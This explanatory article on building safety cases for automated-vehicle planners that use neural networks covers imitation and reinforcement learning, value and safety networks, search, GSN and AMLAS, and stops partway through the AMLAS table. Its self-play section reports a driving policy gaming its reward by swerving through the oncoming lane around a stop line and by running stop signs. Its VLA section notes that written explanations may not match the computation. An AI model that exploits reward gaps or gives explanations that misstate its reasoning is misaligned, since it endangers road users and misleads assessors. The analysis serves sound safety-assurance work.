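# Safety cases for vehicle planners that contain neural networks

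## What a vehicle planner does and what a safety case is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human driver, while it is active. Its planner repeatedly chooses the vehicle's next path and speed. Engineers used to write planners entirely by hand, but many planners now contain neural networks, which propose manoeuvres, score them or estimate whether they lead to danger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Makers of automated vehicles increasingly have to produce one. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations regulations oblige them to demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft regulations by the law firm Sidley, calls the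 safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

### One cycle of driving

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 km/h along a residential street. A van is stopped at the kerb ahead, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. The car's software handles this by repeating five steps.

In the sensing stage, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) stream data into the computer. The camera in *COLA* (2023), a study of computing delays in automated vehicles, delivers 30 frames a second. Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and often into a grid of ground that is free, occupied or hidden from view. It lists the van as a stationary vehicle and marks the ground behind it as hidden. Prediction forecasts where each listed object will be over the next few seconds. The pedestrian is not on the list yet and so has no forecast. Planning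 uses this information to choose a path and a speed, and control converts the choice into throttle, brake and steering commands. The open-source driving platform Apollo divides its software in much this way.

The car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) issues control commands ten times a second, and its planner has to keep the same pace. At 35 km/h, the car travels about a metre between plans. According to *COLA*, engineers expect the time from an event on the road to a driving decision to be under 150 milliseconds, compared with 700 to 1,500 for a human driver. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the human figure as 300 milliseconds, so the size of the machine's advantage depends a good deal on which human estimate is used.

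Delay matters because it uses up road. Say the pedestrian comes into view *d* metres ahead of a car moving at speed *v*, the system takes *t* seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*. The car stops in time if

*v·t* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

Take 10 metres of warning and firm braking at 6 m/s². With a response time of 0.2 seconds, the highest speed that satisfies the inequality is about 35 km/h. With a response time of one second it is about 23 km/h. (The sum ignores the moment the brakes need to build up force, so the real limits are somewhat lower.)

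Large neural networks are slow enough for this to be a problem. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports how long eleven models that drive from sensor data took to produce a plan on a workstation graphics card. Median times ranged from 63 milliseconds to just over four seconds. In simulation, one leading model collided on 80 to 90% of routes when its deadline was shorter than its computing time. One solution is to split the work between two networks. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a large network in the background, which takes nearly a second to refresh its picture of the scene, while a small network issues a new plan from fresh camera images roughly every tenth of a second.

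Something close to the parked-van example happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US crash investigators, describes a driverless Waymo car passing a queue of stopped vehicles near a school at 17 mph (27 km/h). A nine-year-old got out of one of the vehicles and crossed quickly through the gap in front of it. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact under 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from the company's own model and seems to assume the same 17 mph approach. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation by the US road safety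 regulator into the car's earlier behaviour, specifically whether it "exercised appropriate caution" with a school close by and children about. A planner has to choose a suitable speed before anyone is visible and react well once someone appears, and the first is much harder to quantify.

### What the planner receives and returns

Autoware, another open-source platform, publishes its planner's interface in detail. The inputs in Autoware's *Planning component design* include:

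- a map with lanes and traffic rules
- the detected objects, plus cruder obstacle positions for emergency stops
- the grid of occupied and hidden areas
- the state of each traffic light
- the car's own position, speed and acceleration
- the destination

A planner's main output is a trajectory, a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations. It usually has about a hundred points, a tenth of a second apart, covering ten seconds. The car drives only the first one or two points before a new plan replaces the rest. Research models often return less. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes UniAD, a well-known network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory, as returning six waypoints half a second apart.

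*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides a conventional planner's work into three levels: path, behaviour and motion planning. For the car approaching the van, path planning determines that the route continues down this street. Behaviour planning determines that the car will slow down and pass the van without changing lane. Motion planning calculates the exact curve and the speed at each point along it.

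### From written rules to learned planners

Autoware has a hand-written rule for situations like the one with the van. Its *Occlusion Spot* module finds hidden places near the car's path and keeps those from which a pedestrian, moving at an assumed speed, could reach the path before the car gets there. It then calculates a speed from which the car could still brake in time, given a response delay and limits on deceleration and jerk (how abruptly the deceleration changes). This is the inequality above with more terms and about twenty adjustable parameters.

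The module ignores hidden spots behind a guard rail, fence or wall on the map, and those behind moving vehicles, because people do not run out from there. Perception errors produce hidden spots that do not exist, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. The developers call the module a prototype, and their open questions include whether the car should stop short of the hidden spot or creep up to it at 1 km/h. Autoware disables the module by default.

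Street driving involves a great many situations like this one. Fan and colleagues noted in 2018 that scenarios can go beyond what hand-tuned decision rules describe. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* adds that hand-coded planners do not drive the way people do and that they struggle with merging and giving way, where drivers negotiate. A learned planner picks up such behaviour from recordings of human driving, and developers can train it on data from the city where it will work. Many drivers slow down and leave extra room for a parked van without thinking about it. A network that fits recordings of their driving well can reproduce this habit without anyone writing a rule for it.

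Learned planners have not clearly surpassed rule-based ones. Autoware's current version offers a learned planner as an option but keeps the rule-based one as the default. Look replaced UniAD's learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners, keeping its perception unchanged, and nine of them drove better in a photorealistic simulator. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. When a stationary car blocked the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner in 13. There was no gain when other cars steered straight at the vehicle. A newer learned model, however, scores 44.9 on the same scenarios. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) put a rule-based and a learned planner behind a common check, and at-fault collisions in its benchmark fell from 25 for either planner alone to 16.

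### Where the car may drive, and how it stops

Makers argue that their vehicles are safe only within an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive. The car in the example might have an ODD of mapped city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, without snow. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering society SAE. NTSB explains that a Level 4 system drives without human intervention, but only within restricted areas or conditions, and has to manage its own failures and stop safely.

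The fallback is the simpler behaviour, such as braking to a stop in lane, that takes over when the system fails or when a check rejects the planner's proposal. It should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue. Autoware chooses between an emergency stop, a comfortable stop and pulling over to the shoulder according to the severity of the fault. UN drafting documents from spring 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replace the phrase "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer phrase implies only that the risk is reduced, which seems right because a car that stops in its lane blocks traffic, and the driver behind may not expect it to stop.

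Unreasonable risk is risk that society would not accept in the given context. European Union rules on EUR-Lex call for documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to its occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and for as long as it is in service. The developer largely decides how to turn that phrase into a number. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as one possible criterion, and adds that what counts as unreasonable depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. This fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "unreasonable", because pedestrians exposed to the risk have no say in that decision.

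### The safety case

UL 4600 is the standard that most directly concerns safety cases for driverless vehicles. Now in its third edition as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it assumes operation without human supervision. It defines a safety case, in the wording Wagner and Carlan quote, as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to be valid, convincing and easy to follow, and it has to establish that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for one city's streets therefore does not cover another's, and a change to the software can invalidate it.

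Safety cases come from British high-hazard industries. Britain began licensing commercial nuclear plants after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and operators had to justify the safety of each plant to an inspectorate. Wagner and Carlan begin their history in the 1980s, when rules on major accident hazards extended written safety cases to chemical sites. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended a safety case for every offshore installation. That became law in 1992, and the requirement reached railway operators in 1994, as privatisation split the network between companies. In each industry, the people who ran the operation and knew it best had to explain why it was safe. A regulator's checklist might have missed whatever was peculiar to the site. The arrangement suits a new technology, which has no settled checklist.

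The basic pattern has three parts. For the parked van it might run:

- Claim: the car poses no unreasonable risk to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.
- Argument: the planner approaches slowly enough to stop for anyone moving at up to a running pace, and the test situations represent the streets in the ODD.
- Evidence: simulated step-outs at many speeds and distances, track tests with a dummy, and approach speeds logged on real streets.

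A full safety case contains many of these, because engineers keep splitting each claim into sub-claims until some piece of evidence supports each one directly. They often draw the result as a diagram. The reasoning is usually inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion more credible but don't guarantee it. For example, every test result in the third line could be accurate and the claim could still be false if children near schools cross in ways that the simulated children never did.

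### A planner without a specification

In conventional safety engineering, engineers first write a specification of what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test the code against the requirement. The hand-written rule for hidden pedestrians can go through this process. A reviewer can look up the assumed walking speed, ask whether a running child would exceed it, and check the arithmetic.

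A learned planner has no such line for the reviewer to check. Its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights, adjusted during training to fit the data, and no single weight encodes the car's caution near parked vans. If the recordings contain few examples of people stepping out, the planner may not have learned much caution. Autoware's developers give this as a reason why fully learned driving is hard to validate, and they warn that a network trained to imitate people may also learn from drivers who do not stop at stop signs. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that the training objectives of learned planners do not explicitly include traffic regulations.

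Engineers have to rely on statistics. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes reviewing aggregate performance instead of using "custom, rigid test cases". *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) attributes the safety problem to the "probabilistic behavior" of learned components, and judges the older automotive standards insufficient for the higher levels of automation. A success rate over ten thousand simulated vans is evidence about similar vans, so the safety case also has to give reasons to believe that the vans on the next street will be similar.

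The hand-written planner never had a complete specification either. Its developers could not settle whether the vehicle should stop, creep or slow down, and nobody can trace a requirement for "appropriate caution" to code. But they wrote their partial answer in a file, including a number for the pedestrian's speed that other people could read and dispute.

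## Neural policy, value and safety networks inside the planning loop

A planner with learned parts usually splits each planning cycle into proposing and evaluating actions. A policy network proposes an action or trajectory for the current situation. A value network estimates how well things will go if the car follows it, and a safety network estimates whether it leads to danger. For the car approaching the parked van, the policy network might propose passing at 35, 28 or 20 km/h. The value network would probably rate 35 km/h highest, since the car gets further and usually nobody steps out. The safety network ought to give 35 km/h a high danger estimate.

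Few systems use separate policy, value and safety networks. Some judge plans with hand-written code, and some merge everything into one model. The three jobs still fail in different ways, so a safety case needs different evidence for each.

### Policy networks that imitate

A policy network π takes a description *s* of the situation (nearby road users, the map, the car's own motion) and returns an action *a*, or a probability for each possible action. The commonest way to train one is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. Engineers collect recordings in which a human driver met situation *s* and did *a\**, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to

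minimise E[ L( π_θ(*s*), *a\** ) ], averaged over the human recordings

where L measures the discrepancy, often as the distance between the predicted and the driven path.

The average covers only situations that human drivers got into. If a small steering error puts the car half a metre off its line, the network's next output is likely to be worse, because the recordings contain few examples of a car in that position. In a crude model, the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of leaving familiar situations and never returns to them. Over 15 seconds at ten plans a second, it spends about 11 of its 150 steps in unfamiliar situations on average. If it recovered immediately after each error, the figure would be 0.15. For *T* steps and a small error rate ε, the first number grows like ε*T*²/2 and the second like ε*T*.

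A low imitation loss is poor evidence for a safety case, because a network that forecasts human driving well can still drive badly. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They built a small imitation network whose only inputs were the centreline of its lane and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. It scored 86 out of 100 for forecasting the human driver's path, the highest of any planner they tested. When its plans moved the simulated car (closed-loop simulation), its driving score was only 50 to 54, and in one illustrated case its errors accumulated until the car left the road. In a version without the centreline, adding two seconds of past motion to the input raised the forecasting score from 69 to 72 but cut the driving score from 51 to 38, perhaps because the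 network had learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, including its mistakes.

One remedy is to let the learner drive and have an expert label the situations it gets into. This method, DAgger, keeps the imitation loss but averages it over those situations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses DAgger to train networks that take only images as input. The expert is a second network that is given everyone's exact position. The paper compares DAgger with training on human recordings, using the same architecture, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real recordings. A version that returns a single trajectory scored 20.7 after training on human recordings and 33.2 after DAgger. A version that picks among many trajectories improved less, from 35.7 to 38.5, and in the most extreme scenarios it scored higher when trained on human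 recordings (32.5 against 21.6).

### Policy networks that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the developers write a reward *r* for each moment of driving and training adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The simulated car experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, so it gets practice at recovering from them. In self-play, copies of the same policy also control the surrounding traffic.

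Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, scaled self-play to 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human driving. One network of six million parameters controls up to 150 road users on a map. Each road user is rewarded for progress to a goal and for lane-keeping, and penalised for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The weights on these terms vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights, and each has to cope with neighbours whose weights it cannot observe.

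The resulting policy collided in 15 of 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Its developers reviewed all 15 collisions and blamed none on the policy. They attributed nine to sensor noise or faulty starting positions and two to other vehicles running red lights. In the remaining four, simulated pedestrians walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. The record is impressive, but the developers were assessing their own policy, and they note that all of their work took place in simulation.

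Drift matters less for such a policy, but the reward can be wrong. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia and inspected 110 red-light violations by one of them in another simulator. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which only the test simulator penalises. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. This avoided the training penalty for crossing the line on red, because the line spanned only the car's own lane.

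The same policy also ran stop signs, which its reward had no term for. It had learned to give way to approaching vehicles, and in 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, there was no one to give way to. In 14%, however, running the sign created a dangerous situation.

Benchmarks can hide this kind of failure. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Hao He, Haisong Liu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a policy trained entirely by reinforcement learning in traffic scenes from nuPlan. In a side experiment, the team added a penalty for running red lights, and violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan rewards progress and does not count red-light violations. The version of DriveRL with the headline scores has no red-light term in its reward.

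Self-play can also produce conventions that work well among identical drivers but that human drivers do not share, for example about who goes first through a narrow gap. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "effective but alien". They add a training term that keeps the policy close to human demonstrations, and 30 minutes of recordings were enough for the policy to coordinate with human trajectories that were not in its training data.

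### Value networks and search

A value network estimates the sum of future rewards. There are two versions:

*V*(*s*) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … | the car starts in situation *s* ]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) | the car takes action *a* in *s* and ends up in *s′* ]

*V* rates a situation, and *Q* rates an action in that situation. At each training step, the car moves from situation *s* to *s′* and receives a reward *r*. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between *V*(*s*) and the target, *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), where γ is the discount factor. Because the target includes the network's own estimate for *s′*, an error in that estimate can spread to the situations that lead to *s′*.

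To check what their value network had learned, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed the car at every point on a stretch of road and mapped the network's estimates. The estimates were low when the car took a sharp corner too fast or stood still in front of a moving vehicle. A speeding car approaching a queue at a red light lowered the estimate even when the policy could do nothing about it.

Training needs the value network anyway, and developers often discard it afterwards. DriveRL can keep it on board for a short search in each planning cycle:

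1. The policy's most likely action becomes the default, and the planner samples up to 63 alternatives from the policy.
2. It simulates each candidate for five steps. The policy chooses the later actions, and other road users continue along smoothly extrapolated paths.
3. Each candidate gets the score *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γ⁴*r*₄ + γ⁵*V*(*s*₅). If the simulated car crashes, everything after the crash drops out.
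4. The car executes the best alternative only if its score exceeds the default's by 0.03.

Tree search goes further and branches again after every step. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is the best-known example. At each position, it explores the action with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*a* | *s*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the action, *N* counts earlier visits and *c* sets how much to explore. The policy network keeps the tree narrow, and the value network saves the program from playing each game to the end. A driving planner would also have to branch over what other road users might do, and it has perhaps a tenth of a second for the whole tree.

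### Why search finds the value network's mistakes

Suppose 64 candidates are equally good, and the value network's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the candidate with the highest score. The expected maximum of 64 standard normal draws is about 2.3, so the winner's score is too high by about 2.3σ on average. With 8 candidates the excess is 1.4σ, and with 1,000 it is 3.2σ.

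This does no harm if the candidates are equally good, but it can when some are worse and the network is less reliable about them. Suppose 60 candidates are ordinary ways of passing the van, with equal true values and errors of 0.02. The other four are odd manoeuvres, such as a late swerve, with true values lower by 0.1 and errors of 0.2, because training contained few of them. The highest-scoring ordinary candidate will score about 0.05 above its true value, and at least one odd candidate will beat that score roughly two times in three. So the planner usually chooses a worse manoeuvre because the network's estimates for such manoeuvres are less accurate.

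The effect is weaker because candidates resemble one another, and so do their errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the winner's excess falls from 2.3σ to about 0.7σ. Sampling from the policy, as DriveRL does, also helps by keeping most candidates close to the training data. DriveRL's switching margin helps only if it is large compared with the errors. With independent errors and a margin of one σ, the planner would still abandon an equally good default about nine times in ten.

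In the nuPlan tests of *DriveZero*, search raised the mean score from 93.01 to 93.12 with 8 candidates and to 93.57 with 64. On the hard scenarios with reactive traffic, though, every search setting scored lower than no search, by at most 0.33 points over 272 scenarios. This may well be noise, or it may have to do with the extrapolated paths in step 2, which leave out how other drivers respond to the car.

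An imperfect hand-written scorer has the same weakness. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) cites published results for a rule-based planner that considers either 15 or 60 trajectories per cycle. With 60, its score rises from 42.0 to 63.7 on a benchmark of rare situations but drops from 92.3 to 91.6 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios.

Even an accurate value estimate is also limited because it is an average, and rare disasters barely change an average. In DriveRL's reward, a collision subtracts 1 point and forfeits whatever the car would have earned afterwards, for a total loss of at most about 2.4 points. One extra collision in a hundred such moments would be a terrible record for a car, but an alternative that lowers the chance of a collision by that one percentage point gains less than 0.025 in score, which alone would not clear the 0.03 margin.

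### Safety networks

A safety network estimates danger separately, so that progress and comfort cannot compensate for it. The simplest kind returns a probability:

*p*(*s*, τ) = Pr( collision within the next few seconds | the car follows trajectory τ from *s* )

Its training examples are trajectories with a label *y*, equal to 1 if a collision followed and 0 otherwise, and training minimises −[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]. Another kind learns a danger value *D*, which works like *V* with collisions in place of rewards:

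*D*(*s*) = E[ *c* + (1 − *c*) γ*D*(*s′*) ], where *c* is 1 if the car collides in this step and 0 otherwise

This version has no fixed time limit, so it can register danger that is still some way off. DriveRL's value network already has a similar output, one of eight, which tracks only the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. However, the search adds all eight outputs together, so this one does not act as a veto.

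A planner can use the estimate as a penalty and rank candidates by *V* − λ*p*, but a more dangerous candidate can then still rank first if it makes enough progress. Or it can reject every candidate with *p* above a threshold and choose the best of the rest. Dauner and colleagues' planner has a similar hand-written rule, which triggers an emergency stop if the best trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds. Companies also put a separate check after the learned planner. PlusAI (2026), for instance, describes collision checks on every trajectory that its self-play truck planner proposes.

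A safety network can pass a dangerous trajectory (a false clearance) or reject a safe one (a false alarm). Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is dangerous, and the network catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly rejecting 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 trajectories, it correctly rejects 99, misses 1 and raises 999 false alarms, so about ten out of eleven rejections are mistakes. At ten plans a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every ten seconds. If each made the car brake, the car would be undrivable and a hazard to the traffic behind it. The developers will want to raise the threshold for rejection, which increases false clearances.

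Search also makes false clearances worse. If 20 of 64 candidates are dangerous and the network has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, it clears at least one dangerous candidate in 18% of cycles. Dangerous candidates often look attractive in other respects (passing the van at full speed saves time), so the planner may well choose the one that the network missed. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen trajectories is therefore a poor guide to the trajectories that the car ends up driving.

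A safety network is also limited by the labels it is trained on. The camera-based planner in *DriveZero* has a scoring branch that predicts collisions and time to collision for each proposal. Its labels come from the scoring rules of NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates short plans in recorded scenes where other road users do not react. Even perfect predictions of those labels would not account for a driver who brakes or a child who turns back in response to the vehicle.

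### Learned and rule-based planners since 2023

In 2023 the evidence favoured rule-based planners over learned ones. Dauner and colleagues compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 15 seconds each. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old, scored 77 in reactive traffic, while the best learned planner scored 72. Their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, runs the IDM at five target speeds and three sideways offsets, simulates the 15 resulting trajectories for four seconds and picks the best. It scored 92, and an extended version won that year's nuPlan competition. PDM-Closed had an advantage in this test because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's and the simulated traffic also follows the IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with more realistic reactive vehicles, and learned planners did clearly better.

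Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed on the original benchmark. *CaRL* (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning planner with simple rewards on 500 million samples from nuPlan. Wu and colleagues then trained a self-play policy on real street maps filled with parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. The table gives scores on the same 1,118 scenarios with reactive traffic. The DriveRL results come from *DriveZero*, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues' comparison.

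| Planner | How it chooses | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.2 |
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning | 94.3 |
| DriveRL with search | Reinforcement learning and value network | 94.5 |

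The change came from reinforcement learning. Planners trained only by imitation still score well below rule-based planners. Differences of a fraction of a point among the top planners probably mean little, since the groups ran their own evaluations.

The gap is wider on InterPlan, a set of 80 rare situations such as accident sites, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians. TerraZero scored 70.9 there, PDM-Closed 42 and the imitation planners between 4 and 37. Wu and colleagues point out that these situations resemble scenes the policy had practised. This makes the result weaker evidence about rare situations that nobody thought to include in its training.

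Claims to have surpassed human drivers need some care. On NAVSIM, the strongest camera-based version of *DriveZero* scores 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human, who loses points almost entirely on progress. The model scores higher because it makes more progress (92.5 compared with 87.5), but it is slightly worse at avoiding collisions (99.2 compared with a perfect 100). A safety case would have to weigh progress and collision avoidance very differently.

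### End-to-end and vision-language-action planners

Most of the planners above receive a list of objects with exact positions, whereas an end-to-end planner takes sensor data and returns a trajectory. The term "end-to-end" is a little misleading, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains, because such a network can still have distinct modules. The term refers to training in which the error in the final trajectory adjusts every part of the network, including the part that processes images.

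Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system in which a fast module combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and produces trajectories and signals for checking them. A separate network, the Critic, evaluates recorded and simulated driving and helps train the planner. Waymo keeps an explicit list of objects inside the system partly because engineers can check it. According to Understanding AI, Tesla and Wayve emphasise a single large network, although Wayve's diagram also contains a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public.

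In the camera-based *DriveZero* planner, one model with 338 million parameters fills the policy, value and safety roles. One branch proposes 64 trajectories, and another uses the same image features to predict each trajectory's progress, comfort and collision risk. If those features miss a pedestrian behind a van, the proposed trajectory will be too fast and its estimated collision risk will be too low. This is a common-cause failure because one error defeats both branches. The second branch therefore adds much less protection than an independent check would, even though it has a separate output.

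The camera-based planner also learns by imitation. It copies DriveRL's trajectories instead of a human's, but only in recorded scenes. It never drives in a simulator during training, so unlike DriveRL it gets no practice recovering from its own errors. On HUGSIM, where errors can build up, it scores 39.4 out of 100, or 46.6 after training on 237,000 additional simulated scenes outside the usual range. That improvement fits the drift explanation, though more data of any kind might have helped.

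A vision-language-action (VLA) planner builds on a model that handles both images and text. It can take instructions in words and returns driving actions with a written explanation. Its appeal is general knowledge, which could help it interpret things like a police officer's hand signals that are hard to cover with rules and rare in recordings. Its drawbacks are long, unpredictable response times and poor judgement of exact positions. On NAVSIM, the VLA planners AutoVLA and DriveVLA-W0 score 89.1 and 90.2, below the 94.8 of the basic camera-based DriveZero.

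Language also creates a new hazard because passengers can give the car dangerous instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. The paper's safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) planner that drives in simulation, therefore needs one branch to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it carries out safe ones. The planner's written explanations may reassure passengers, but nothing in the basic design guarantees that they describe the computation that chose the trajectory, so an assessor should probably treat them as one more output to test.

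The table pairs each failure with evidence that would bring it to light.

| Network | Characteristic failure | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained by imitation | Small errors carry the car away from recorded situations | Closed-loop runs from displaced positions and headings, with a count of recoveries |
| Policy, trained by reinforcement learning | Exploits gaps in the reward, or adopts conventions that people do not share | Separate violation counts for every traffic rule, including rules missing from the reward; runs among human-like drivers |
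| Value network | Overestimates the trajectories that search selects | Predicted against actual returns for the selected trajectories, at several numbers of candidates |
| Safety network, false clearance | Passes a dangerous trajectory | Miss rate on dangerous trajectories that the planner itself ranks highest |
| Safety network, false alarm | Rejects a safe trajectory | Rejections per hour of ordinary driving, and the braking they cause |
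| End-to-end planner | One perception error corrupts the proposal and its danger estimate together | Tests that hide or blur a road user and record whether both outputs fail at once |
| Vision-language-action planner | Follows an unsafe instruction or answers too late | Unsafe instructions in many traffic situations; longest response times on the vehicle's own computer |

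## How the safety argument reaches down to a neural network

The top claim of a driving safety case covers the whole vehicle on every street in its ODD, whereas a value network turns one candidate trajectory into a number. Engineers break the top claim into progressively narrower claims until they reach one they can test on the network itself.

### Writing the argument down

The pattern of claim, argument and evidence in the parked-van example is already a notation, called claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) expresses the same reasoning as a tree diagram with more kinds of box. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its main elements:

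- A goal is a claim, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles".
- A strategy explains how a goal divides into sub-goals, for example one each for perception, planning and braking.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context limits the claim, for example to one ODD and one software version.
- An assumption is something that the argument relies on without supporting it.
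- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of a threshold.

GSN also has a symbol for a goal that still lacks support, and another for a blank to fill in later. Blanks let engineers write an argument once as a pattern and reuse it for other systems. Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous when the new system does not fit the old argument.

A tidy diagram can rest on weak evidence. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN gives little guidance on judging whether evidence is good enough. Some teams also draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. CAE has the same weaknesses.

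### From a city to one network

Acceptance criteria turn "no unreasonable risk" into conditions that engineers can check. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global criteria, which apply statistics to the vehicle's overall performance, from scenario-based criteria, which concern the risk in particular situations. A safety case needs both, because a car that avoided most rear-end collisions could have fewer total injuries than human drivers and still be worse than them at passing parked vans. The usual baseline is human driving. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), both the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's automated driving rules use it.

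From there the argument goes from a hazard to a requirement on the vehicle, and then to a requirement on one component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into the junction. The developers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that figure by the number of signs along those 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the developers can work out how many of those frames the network has to get right. In the example, the network must detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It must also make false detections in fewer than 1% of frames and keep its position error within 1.2 metres.

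Whether these numbers are adequate depends heavily on the rest of the vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate allows a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the requirement is adequate only if later software ignores isolated detections. Averaging the 95% figure over all signs would also hide cases where a sign behind a branch is invisible in nearly every frame.

The developers also have to translate the three requirements into something they can measure during training. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score that combines finding, classifying and locating objects, and require at least 0.90. A score of 0.90 does not by itself imply 95% detection within 80 metres, so the safety case must justify the claim that any network reaching 0.90 also meets the three requirements. Errors in this step can easily go unnoticed.

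### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), divides this work into six stages. Each stage has a GSN pattern with its own main claim.

| Stage | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets its share of the vehicle's safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the vehicle, the component and the environment, plus the claims of the later stages |
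| Requirements | The measurable requirements capture what the safety requirements intended | Expert review, or simulation of a component that just meets them |
| Data | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the network | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| Learning | The development process is sound, and the network passes internal tests | Log of design decisions, internal test results |
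| Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that its developers have not used | Independent tests and sometimes mathematical proof |
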